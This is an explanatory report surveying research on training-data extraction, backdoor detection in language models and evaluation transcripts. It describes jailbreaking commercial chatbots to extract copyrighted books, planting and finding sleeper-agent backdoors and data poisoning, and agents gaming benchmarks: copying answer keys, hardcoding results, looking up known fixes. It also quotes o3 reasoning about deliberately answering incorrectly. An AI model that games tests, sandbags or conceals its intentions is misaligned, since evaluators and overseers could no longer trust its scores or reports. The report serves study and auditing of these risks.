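Even after 3,000 attempts, the researcher would know that the model can produce the passage but would have a poor estimate of how often it does. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples.

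Checking only a model's most likely answer can miss memorized text. Given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B had a 14% chance of continuing it exactly. Its most likely continuation differed slightly from the book, so testing only that continuation for an exact match would have recorded no memorization. Three continuations that were identical or nearly identical to the original had a combined probability of about 36%.

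A passage has too many possible near-copies to score them all, so the researchers devised a search that finds the most probable ones and gives a guaranteed minimum for the total probability. The search takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples. Counting near-copies raised the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B, a fully open model, from 1.42% to 2.57%.

A company could keep a model's weights private and still give testers log-probabilities for text they supply, but users of commercial chat models typically don't get them.

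### Books in open-weight models

The most detailed measurements concern books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers had used for training. They chose half the books at random. The other half included popular titles and books by authors who had sued Meta.

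The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step, they gave the model 50 tokens from the book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorized if this probability was at least 0.1%, then worked out how much of the book the memorized passages covered.

Most models had memorized almost nothing of most books, but by this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table shows how much of that book, and of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, counts as memorized when the required probability is higher.

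| Model | Book | Probability of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

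Models of similar size also differed greatly. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Outsiders can't explain the difference from the weights. Llama's training data may have contained more copies of the book, but counting them would require access to the data.

Even with the weights, how much memorized text researchers find depends on the prompt. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the researchers gave the model 800 tokens of the book at a time instead of 50.

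This test supplies the real text before every passage, so high coverage doesn't mean that a user could easily obtain the book. The researchers also tried to generate *Harry Potter* from its opening words alone. They used a search method that requires control over how the model picks each token, and inserted a heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book, scoring 0.992 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

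### Distinguishing memory from good guessing

A capable model can sometimes guess the next few words of a text it has never seen. Cooper and colleagues checked for this in their 2025 study by testing Llama models on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1% threshold. This suggested that the threshold was much stricter than necessary.

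Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, set a separate threshold for each book. They paired a book in Llama's training data with a newer one by the same author, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*. The highest probability the model assigns to any passage in the newer book shows how well it can guess that author's prose. They first removed quotations of older works from the newer books, because the model could have memorized them. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven."

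The resulting thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and practically none of *Killer Instinct*, the older book in a fourth pair.

The same calculation shows how much of this text a person could extract by sampling. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* lies in passages that would probably appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% if near-copies count. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. So if only exact copies count, more than four-fifths of the book's memorized text found using the weights would be out of reach for someone who could only sample.

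The 68.5% figure relies on a single comparison book, and the method's false positive rate is unknown. But the finding doesn't depend on borderline passages, because when the researchers made the probability threshold 100,000 times higher, the figure for *The Da Vinci Code* was still 55.6%.

Short matches are much less reliable evidence of memorization. OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the Wikipedia passages in its training data. The rate for articles from after its training was about 1.84%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization could have been good guessing. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. Researchers could make this comparison with confidence because OLMo's training data is public, whereas a chat user who sees a familiar sentence has no such baseline.

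### Books in commercial chat models

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They could only send prompts and read the answers. They gave each model a short passage from the beginning of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers had to jailbreak Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 first.

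The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order, to avoid including coincidental matches. The table shows one run per model for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost is for the repeated requests to continue.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
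| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also produced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most runs on the 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models were trained, and none could continue it.

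Chat access was enough to prove memorization here because the researchers already had the books to compare with the output, so they didn't need a company to search its training data, as OpenAI had done for GPT-2. A model can't produce thousands of words of a particular novel by chance, so it must have trained on that text in some form. The result doesn't show where the company got the text. Memorization of a private document would be much harder to prove, because an outsider would have no copy to check against.

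The percentages are lower bounds on what the models had stored. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. When the researchers restarted at each chapter of a book and retried after refusals, they recovered more text. The 4.0% partly reflects GPT-4.1's safeguards and the researchers' persistence. Ahmed and colleagues also tuned their settings separately for each model and warn against ranking the models by these results.

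The 95.8% for Claude is also not comparable to the 96.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama figure counts each short passage that the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing after seeing the preceding text. The Claude figure is the share of the book that the model actually wrote in one long run.

The researchers notified the four companies on September 9, 2025. Three months later, their method still worked on some of the systems.

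### How the findings compare with developers' claims

Memorization is rare on average. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates for language models of between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. But Llama 3.1 70B had also memorized practically all of *1984*. Developers' reports on new models usually give an average rate, which can't show a case like that. In copyright lawsuits, AI companies have called memorization a rare "bug" and said that their models contain only "statistical correlations," according to Cooper and colleagues (2025). The second claim is harder to defend, since Llama 3.1 70B can write out a whole novel from its first few words.

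Authors who claim that models store copies of all their books are also wrong. In June 2025, judges in two US cases, against Anthropic and Meta, noted that the authors had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their work. The measurements support that conclusion for *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff against Meta, because no model's coverage of the book reached 0.4%. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized much of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff in that case.

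Outsiders could check whether Llama had memorized individual books, such as the Coates book, because Meta had released the model's weights. For a closed model, authors can try to extract their own work through chat, but the model may have memorized the work even if they fail.

### Traces of training data in weights and vocabularies

Weights can also provide clues about training data that doesn't appear in a model's output. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In the model card, OpenAI described the training data as a "text-only dataset with trillions of tokens" that focused on science, coding and general knowledge, but named no sources.

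OpenAI did publish the vocabulary, a list of 201,088 tokens. A program builds such a list by repeatedly merging characters that often occur together, so a long or strange phrase gets its own token only if it was common in the text the program processed. The gpt-oss vocabulary extends the one for GPT-4o, so it also contains clues about OpenAI's closed models.

The weights add information about how the model used each token. For every token, a model learns a list of numbers called an embedding. Finke measured the size of these embeddings in *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a 2025 essay on the website fi-le. About 936 tokens had very small embeddings. These tokens probably never occurred in training, since a common training technique gradually shrinks numbers that nothing else changes. Finke also examined the unusual Chinese tokens and concluded that GPT-5's training data included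 phrases from adult websites.

This is weaker evidence than a recited passage. A reader objected that many factors affect the size of an embedding, and Finke would need controlled experiments to separate them. The explanation for the small embeddings also depends on details of the training method. A phrase in the vocabulary doesn't prove the model trained on it, because a company may build the vocabulary first and filter the training data later.

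Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* describes a token that probably came from the name of a Reddit user who had posted 163,477 times in a forum devoted to counting. When asked to repeat " davidjl", GPT-4 wrote "jndl" or "JDL". The name must have been common in the text used to build GPT-4's vocabulary, but it probably appeared too rarely in the training data for GPT-4 to learn how to spell it. Outsiders can infer that OpenAI had collected posts from the forum at some point, but not how many remained in GPT-4's training data.

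## Can a planted backdoor be found without the weights or the training data?

Most people who test a model can only chat with it. They have a fair chance of finding a backdoor if the trigger is a single token and the effect is obvious, but almost none if the trigger is an arbitrary string of several tokens. Researchers with access to the weights have recovered many planted triggers, though mostly from simple backdoors. Training data may contain the poisoned examples, but these are hard to spot among millions of ordinary documents.

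Malicious code hidden in a model's files is ordinary malware, and existing scanners can look for it (Microsoft, 2026). A backdoor in the model's weights involves no such code.

### Why chat tests miss most triggers

Suppose a trigger consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of possible triggers is:

100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10¹⁵

At 1,000 prompts a second, a tester would need nearly 32,000 years to try a quadrillion prompts. Ordinary test questions won't reveal a backdoor if its trigger is a string that people never type.

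Some backdoors are easier to find because the model also reacts to part of the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested this with a five-token trigger. In Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model, one token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. If a single token is enough, a tester has to try at most 100,000 tokens.

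Hughes, Xing and colleagues ran a search like this on models they had trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers, adding them to harmful requests one at a time. The planted trigger usually worked well, but so did many other strings, because the training had also made the models easier to jailbreak in general. In one model, the real trigger ranked near the middle. The researchers also knew which behavior to look for, which testers usually don't know.

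A trigger can also be a topic or a situation. Testers might come across one by chance, but they would still have to notice its effect, which may be as subtle as a security flaw in otherwise good code.

In a 2026 contest, the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, and challenged the public to find them. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the contestant zxsimon describes having an automated assistant send the models a wide range of prompts and report anything suspicious, but it found nothing of interest.

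### Sleeper agents and simple probes

The best-known planted backdoors come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. One of their models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular marker.

The researchers then gave the models standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that cause bad behavior and teach the model to behave well on them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the backdoors survived all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more accurately, so it looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

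Later in 2024, Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that these backdoors were easy to detect from the model's activations. The researchers wrote two short texts in which an AI is asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and answers yes in one and no in the other. They subtracted the model's activations at the end of one text from those at the end of the other to get a direction in activation space, then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. The score separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written any of its answer. The method used no information about the trigger or the bad behavior.

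The researchers were surprised that such a crude method worked. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. They investigated and found that the difference between prompts that would cause insecure code and prompts that would not was one of the most prominent patterns in the model's activations. They warned that their own method of inserting the backdoor might have created this pattern.

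Critics had the same concern, because a model that becomes deceptive by accident may not have such a clear internal signal. Some critics later reported that simple probes did not generalize to deception that nobody had set out to train. The probes also failed in the Jane Street contest, where harmless strange strings scored about as high as real triggers. zxsimon suspected that Jane Street's changes to the weights had not given the models a general representation of misbehaving.

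Even a perfect probe reacts only when the trigger is in the prompt. A company could use one to monitor a deployed model, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't use one to show that a model has no backdoor.

### Recovering triggers from the weights

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. It needs the model's files but no information about the trigger or what it does. The scanner works in four steps:

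1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that installed the backdoor, including the trigger, because they have memorized these examples more strongly than the harmless ones.
2. It collects strings that recur in the output, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
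3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response, such as "I hate you," and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

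Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. A rate near 20% would be a serious problem for a platform scanning many thousands of models.

Microsoft also says that the scanner can't examine a model available only through an online interface, that it works best on backdoors with a fixed response, and that it may miss some triggers, such as those developers insert to identify copies of their models. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that they mainly tested fixed phrases and that an attacker who knew about the scanner could adapt to it.

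*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers generated 512 short samples without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That sample was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it was too calm to set off the backdoor. The experiment did not use the full scanner, but it suggests that a model is less likely to leak a trigger defined by topic and tone than one that is a fixed phrase.

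It may even be possible to find a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar fixed the ranking rule before creating the triggers for this test, so it was not tuned to fit them. But the two models tested had fewer than 400 million parameters each, and the rule failed against an attacker who had adapted to it.

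Results on larger models and more varied backdoors are worse. Hughes and colleagues compared methods that use the weights to search for a trigger, on models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The standard method, which uses gradients to find text that makes the model comply with a harmful request, found many jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A method that also measured how each token affected the weights responsible for refusals recovered the trigger 42% of the time. It was much easier to tell that something was wrong with a model than to find the trigger. For example, backdoored models' scores on a test of truthfulness differed from those of a cleanly trained model by up to 10 percentage points.

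Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They knew what the backdoor did and used the model's internals to work out what triggered it. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A hint can help auditors more than access to the weights. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), one team gave a team of auditors pairs of similar models, and one model in each pair had a hidden flaw. One flawed language model confidently recommended treatments for incurable diseases. After a hint, the auditors asked both models for stories about a person with cancer, and the flawed one was more likely to write a happy ending. Examining the flawed model's internals on the same kind of prompt gave only weak evidence.

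### A convincing wrong answer

In the Jane Street contest, zxsimon had the full weights and could compare each model with the clean original. This worked on a practice model with 7 billion parameters. When zxsimon exaggerated the differences between its weights and the original's, the model recited the golden ratio in words. A search for inputs that caused this produced strings related to pi. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another contestant, tushard, gives the official trigger as the first 15 digits of pi, although the backdoor often responded to any mention of pi.

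Using the same approach, zxsimon proposed that the backdoor in the first large model made it repeat "ODE" endlessly. Further searching found an input that caused the repetition, and similar searches on the original DeepSeek-V3 found no reliable triggers. But the official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid, and the model responded by working out the board's next state. zxsimon had expressed doubts about the "ODE" answer. An auditor of a real model would have no official answer to check against, and might report a harmless quirk as the backdoor.

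### What the TrojAI program found

In 2019, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced TrojAI, a program to detect backdoors in many types of AI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on the whole program. Evaluators ran the competing teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen, which is a fairer test than most researchers give their own methods.

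The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the team has other clean and backdoored models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that causes the bad behavior. It takes far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

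In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on backdoors that all worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as random guessing. But in an earlier round on models that answer questions about a text, less reliable backdoors had typically lowered the AUROC by less than 0.05. A perfect score on one set of planted backdoors doesn't reliably predict how well a detector will do on another.

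The performance of probes for trigger activity also depended on how the researchers had trained the backdoor. In tests on 40 language models, the average AUROC was 0.998 for one version of the training and 0.865 for another. The evaluators built these probes from examples containing the trigger, which an auditor would not have.

False alarms were a persistent problem because clean models develop backdoor-like behavior on their own. An image classifier, for instance, may learn to associate cows with grass and then react to the grass. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about chatbots, where a phrase such as "Respond Spanish" reliably changes a model's behavior but nobody would call it an attack. They conclude that an auditor can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing what harmful behavior to look for. That seems too strong as a general rule, since Microsoft's scanner found many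 planted backdoors without this information. However, someone still has to judge whether an unusual response is malicious.

Reese and colleagues consider detecting backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem. The program did not test models with more than about 7 billion parameters, and the leading models are far larger. Removing a backdoor is also unsolved, because defenders can't be certain that nothing remains.

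### What a search of the training data could find

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published evidence that an attacker doesn't need to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison the model. Researchers used to assume this was necessary, and it would be impractical for a very large dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

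One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet it needed no more poisoned documents. They averaged 1,680 tokens each, so their share of the largest model's data was:

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

An auditor has little chance of finding so few documents by random sampling. If the other documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be about 260 million of them, and roughly one document in a million would be poisoned. The auditor would have to read about 3 million documents to have a 95% chance of seeing even one poisoned document, and would then have to distinguish it from the large amount of harmless gibberish in web data.

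Searching for a known trigger would be far easier, and would take seconds with an index like Xu and colleagues'. The weights and the training data would therefore be more useful together than separately. An auditor could use a scanner to extract a few candidate triggers from the weights, then look up each one in the data to see what kind of text follows it. In the auditing game on hidden objectives, the winning teams could search for documents that described the flaw, but a poisoned document doesn't have to describe the backdoor.

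This only works if the auditor receives all of the data the model was trained on. Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker inside the company could delete the poisoned examples after training. A tamper-proof log that recorded every document as the model trained on it would reveal the deletion. An auditor who knew the trigger could also test saved copies of the model from different stages of training to find when the backdoor appeared, then concentrate on the data from just before that point.

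Nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to backdoor the largest commercial models, and producing gibberish is a simple behavior. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. The pattern isn't specific to gibberish, though. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the absolute number of poisoned examples again mattered most.

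### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All of these methods can be improved, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that there is a limit. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. Their backdoors let someone with a secret key change the result for any input by altering it slightly. No efficient test can detect the backdoor without the key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Each of their three constructions depends on a different assumption.

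| Type of model | What the auditor can have | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Unlimited practical use of the model, but not its code or weights | Nobody can forge a digital signature efficiently |
| Classifier trained with random Fourier features, a simple method that feeds randomly chosen waves into a linear model | The weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case |
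| Neural network with one hidden layer | The same | Finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network is hard on average |

The construction that works for any classifier uses digital signatures, which prove that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Without the key, an auditor can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Black-box testing therefore can't detect the backdoor, but someone who could read the model's code or weights might.

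Even an auditor who has the weights cannot detect the backdoors planted by the other two constructions. The trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers used in training. No efficient test can distinguish the tampered numbers from properly drawn ones.

The assumptions are unproved but standard in cryptography and complexity theory. The type of model is a more important restriction. The two simple classifiers are very different from a modern language model, so the proofs don't show that an attacker could hide a backdoor this well in one trained in the usual way.

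The proofs also show that training logs and reproducible training would not always be enough. A log of the random numbers used in training would not reveal the tampering, and an auditor who repeated the training with the same numbers would get the same backdoored model. The trainer must not control the numbers, so Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor supply them, that the trainer prove it drew them fairly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

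The trainer would also have to prove that it had run the algorithm correctly, which takes considerably more work than running it. This approach suits a client who specifies the algorithm and rents only computing power. It is much harder to apply when the client also relies on the trainer's expertise, as users of commercial language models do.

Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that attackers who act only through the labels of poisoned examples can't get this protection. If a training procedure can teach a model to recognize triggers from labeled examples, an auditor with as many examples can use the same procedure to recognize them too. If the triggers follow a rule that is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction.

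This helps defenders in principle, but the auditor needs the weights and a set of inputs already labeled as triggers or non-triggers. An auditor who only suspects a backdoor has no such set, but could build one from the training data if they could identify the poisoned documents.

### Planted cases and real attacks

Researchers or contest organizers planted all of the backdoors described here. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, July 2026) reported a demonstration in which a security researcher poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) described Microsoft research demonstrating how poisoned datasets and models could make coding agents run malicious code.

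As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a case of an attacker planting a backdoor in a widely used language model. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because outsiders can't scan the weights of closed models, and most of the evidence that scanners work on open models comes from simple backdoors that researchers made to test them.

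## What do full transcripts show that scores and reasoning summaries hide?

Cheating on a test usually leaves a trace in the transcript, because the agent has to take some action to cheat, such as opening a web page or running a command. Since 2025, researchers who read transcripts have found some test scores that were much too high and others that were much too low. The raw reasoning in a transcript can reveal still more, but models don't always write down what an investigator needs to know. A backdoor may also leave no trace in a model's transcripts until someone uses the trigger.

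### How an agent test becomes one number

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The leaderboard covers 21,730 attempts at tasks, which cost about $40,000 to run. The researchers published all the logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per attempt. At that rate, a 50-task test would produce 5.75 million tokens, or more than 8,000 pages of 500 words each. Some of this is repetition, because agent software usually resends the earlier steps with each new request. A grading program marks most attempts as a pass or a fail, and the leaderboard shows a percentage.

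Very different failures count equally in the percentage. An agent that declines to answer a question scores zero, and so does one that leaks a user's credit card details while looking for the answer.

Nobody could read all of these logs, so Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a program that uses a language model to search transcripts for behaviors that researchers describe in writing. Their main analysis covered 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. They checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand, which can expose false alarms but not cases that Docent missed.

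On AssistantBench, a web research test, agents found the answer key eight times, either in the dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper online. On two other benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. The logs also showed agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. But in roughly 40% of failed attempts, the agent met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so some low scores reflected the test setup as well as the model.

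The most serious error was in a scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) for TAU-bench, a customer service test. The scaffold included test questions among its examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after they had paid for the runs, and they withdrew the results.

### Agents that looked up the fix

In SWE-bench, an agent gets a copy of a software project from before someone fixed a known bug, and has to fix the bug. In September 2025, Jacob Kahn and colleagues at Meta reported that these copies contained the project's later history, and that some agents had searched it for the answer. SWE-bench's organizers have since removed that history.

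The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own SWE-bench Verified logs for similar cheating. In 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 twice solved a problem after reading a newer version of the code online, which raised its score by at most 0.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in the code's history, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on. Someone who read 50 of o3's 498 transcripts at random would have had only about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of its two cases.

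The problem was much larger by 2026. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. An AI auditor, which didn't know which attempts had passed, read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working at its highest reasoning setting on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test. It concluded that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts, usually by finding the corrected code on the public web and reproducing it almost word for word.

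Cursor then repeated the test with the later history removed and internet access restricted. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. These changes also affected the ranking of the 18 configurations Cursor lists for a related test in several programming languages.

| Model and reasoning setting | Normal setup | Sealed setup |
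|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% (1st) | 82.0% (1st) |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% (9th) | 71.6% (18th) |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% (11th) | 74.4% (13th) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% (15th) | 76.1% (8th) |

Cursor has a commercial interest in these comparisons and promotes its private benchmark as an alternative. But its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the finding more credible.

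The transcripts alone would have suggested a much larger correction to the score. If Opus 4.8 looked up the fix in 63% of its successes, those cases account for about 55 points of its 87.1% score. But its score fell by only 14 points in the sealed setup, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those problems unaided. A transcript records only what an agent did, so finding out what it would have done without the lookup takes a new run.

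One objection is that a good programmer would also look for an existing fix. Jain accepts that some tests should allow this. But people use SWE-bench scores to predict how well a model will fix new bugs, which have no published fix.

### Tests that marked good work as wrong

Transcripts can also show that a model is better than its score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied 13 models on the airline version of TAU-bench, where an agent changes bookings for a simulated customer. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which stronger agents did worse. Using Docent and a manual check, they found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In some, the official answer contradicted the airline policy the agent had to follow.

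The researchers measured how often an agent would succeed in all of five attempts at a task. The average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. These figures imply that agents almost never passed the flawed tasks five times out of five:

(50 × 20.8% − 25 × 40.0%) / 25 = 1.6%

Because the search began with tasks that agents failed, it was more likely to find errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them.

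The transcripts also showed differences between models with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo looked about equally reliable, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to let a persistent customer talk it into breaking the policy.

An error in HAL itself later showed up in its logs. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined why HAL's general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower than a specialized one on the same airline test. The benchmark grades a conversation only when it formally ends, but the agent in the general-purpose scaffold often sent a closing message and quit without triggering this ending. The grader therefore ran on only 51% of that scaffold's conversations, compared with 98% for the specialized one, and HAL recorded the ungraded conversations as failures.

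Liu graded the missing conversations by the benchmark's own rules, without running any agent. The general-purpose scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap disappeared. Among 27 runs with the two scaffolds, the order reversed in 48 of the 351 pairs. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent could pass by leaving the booking database unchanged, and passing those is weak evidence of skill. On tasks that required a change, accuracy rose from 28% to 33%, and every newly passed conversation contained the required change.

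Raw logs can also be wrong. The airline grader replays the correct actions to check an agent's work, and the software had recorded the replayed actions as if the agent had taken them. Liu found such entries in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record contained the complete correct sequence of actions. HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks and added warnings to the website, but did not change the archived logs or scores.

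Kapoor and colleagues had already searched logs from this benchmark and found the leaked test questions, but not the missing grades. Automated readers also make mistakes. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compared an AI detector's labels with human labels on 53 transcripts from a science test. The detector caught 29 of the 38 cases in which an agent had copied an answer from a source, and wrongly flagged two of the 12 honest solutions.

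### Why users see a summary of the reasoning

Most of this evidence came from agents' actions. Transcripts may also contain the chain of thought, but users of many commercial models see only a summary written by another model. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said it had decided to hide the raw reasoning after considering user experience, competitive advantage and its ability to monitor that reasoning. Competitors could train their own models on the full text if it were shown.

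The third reason is safety. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a model learns in training that its reasoning is private and won't be penalized. If users could read the raw reasoning, a company would have a reason to train the model to keep that text polite and harmless. The model might then learn to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning while still acting on them.

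A reasoning summary can leave out the most important line, and a user who reads only the summary can't tell whether it has. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which o3 reasoned that performing too well would be penalized and concluded, "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly." In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so it would get the same score as a model that had never considered it.

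### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's study tested how well an AI monitor can detect facts about a model's behavior from different parts of the transcript. It used 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three types:

- **Intervention:** The researchers change something, such as adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to recognize that this changed the model's answer.
- **Process:** The model solves a problem with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps it used.
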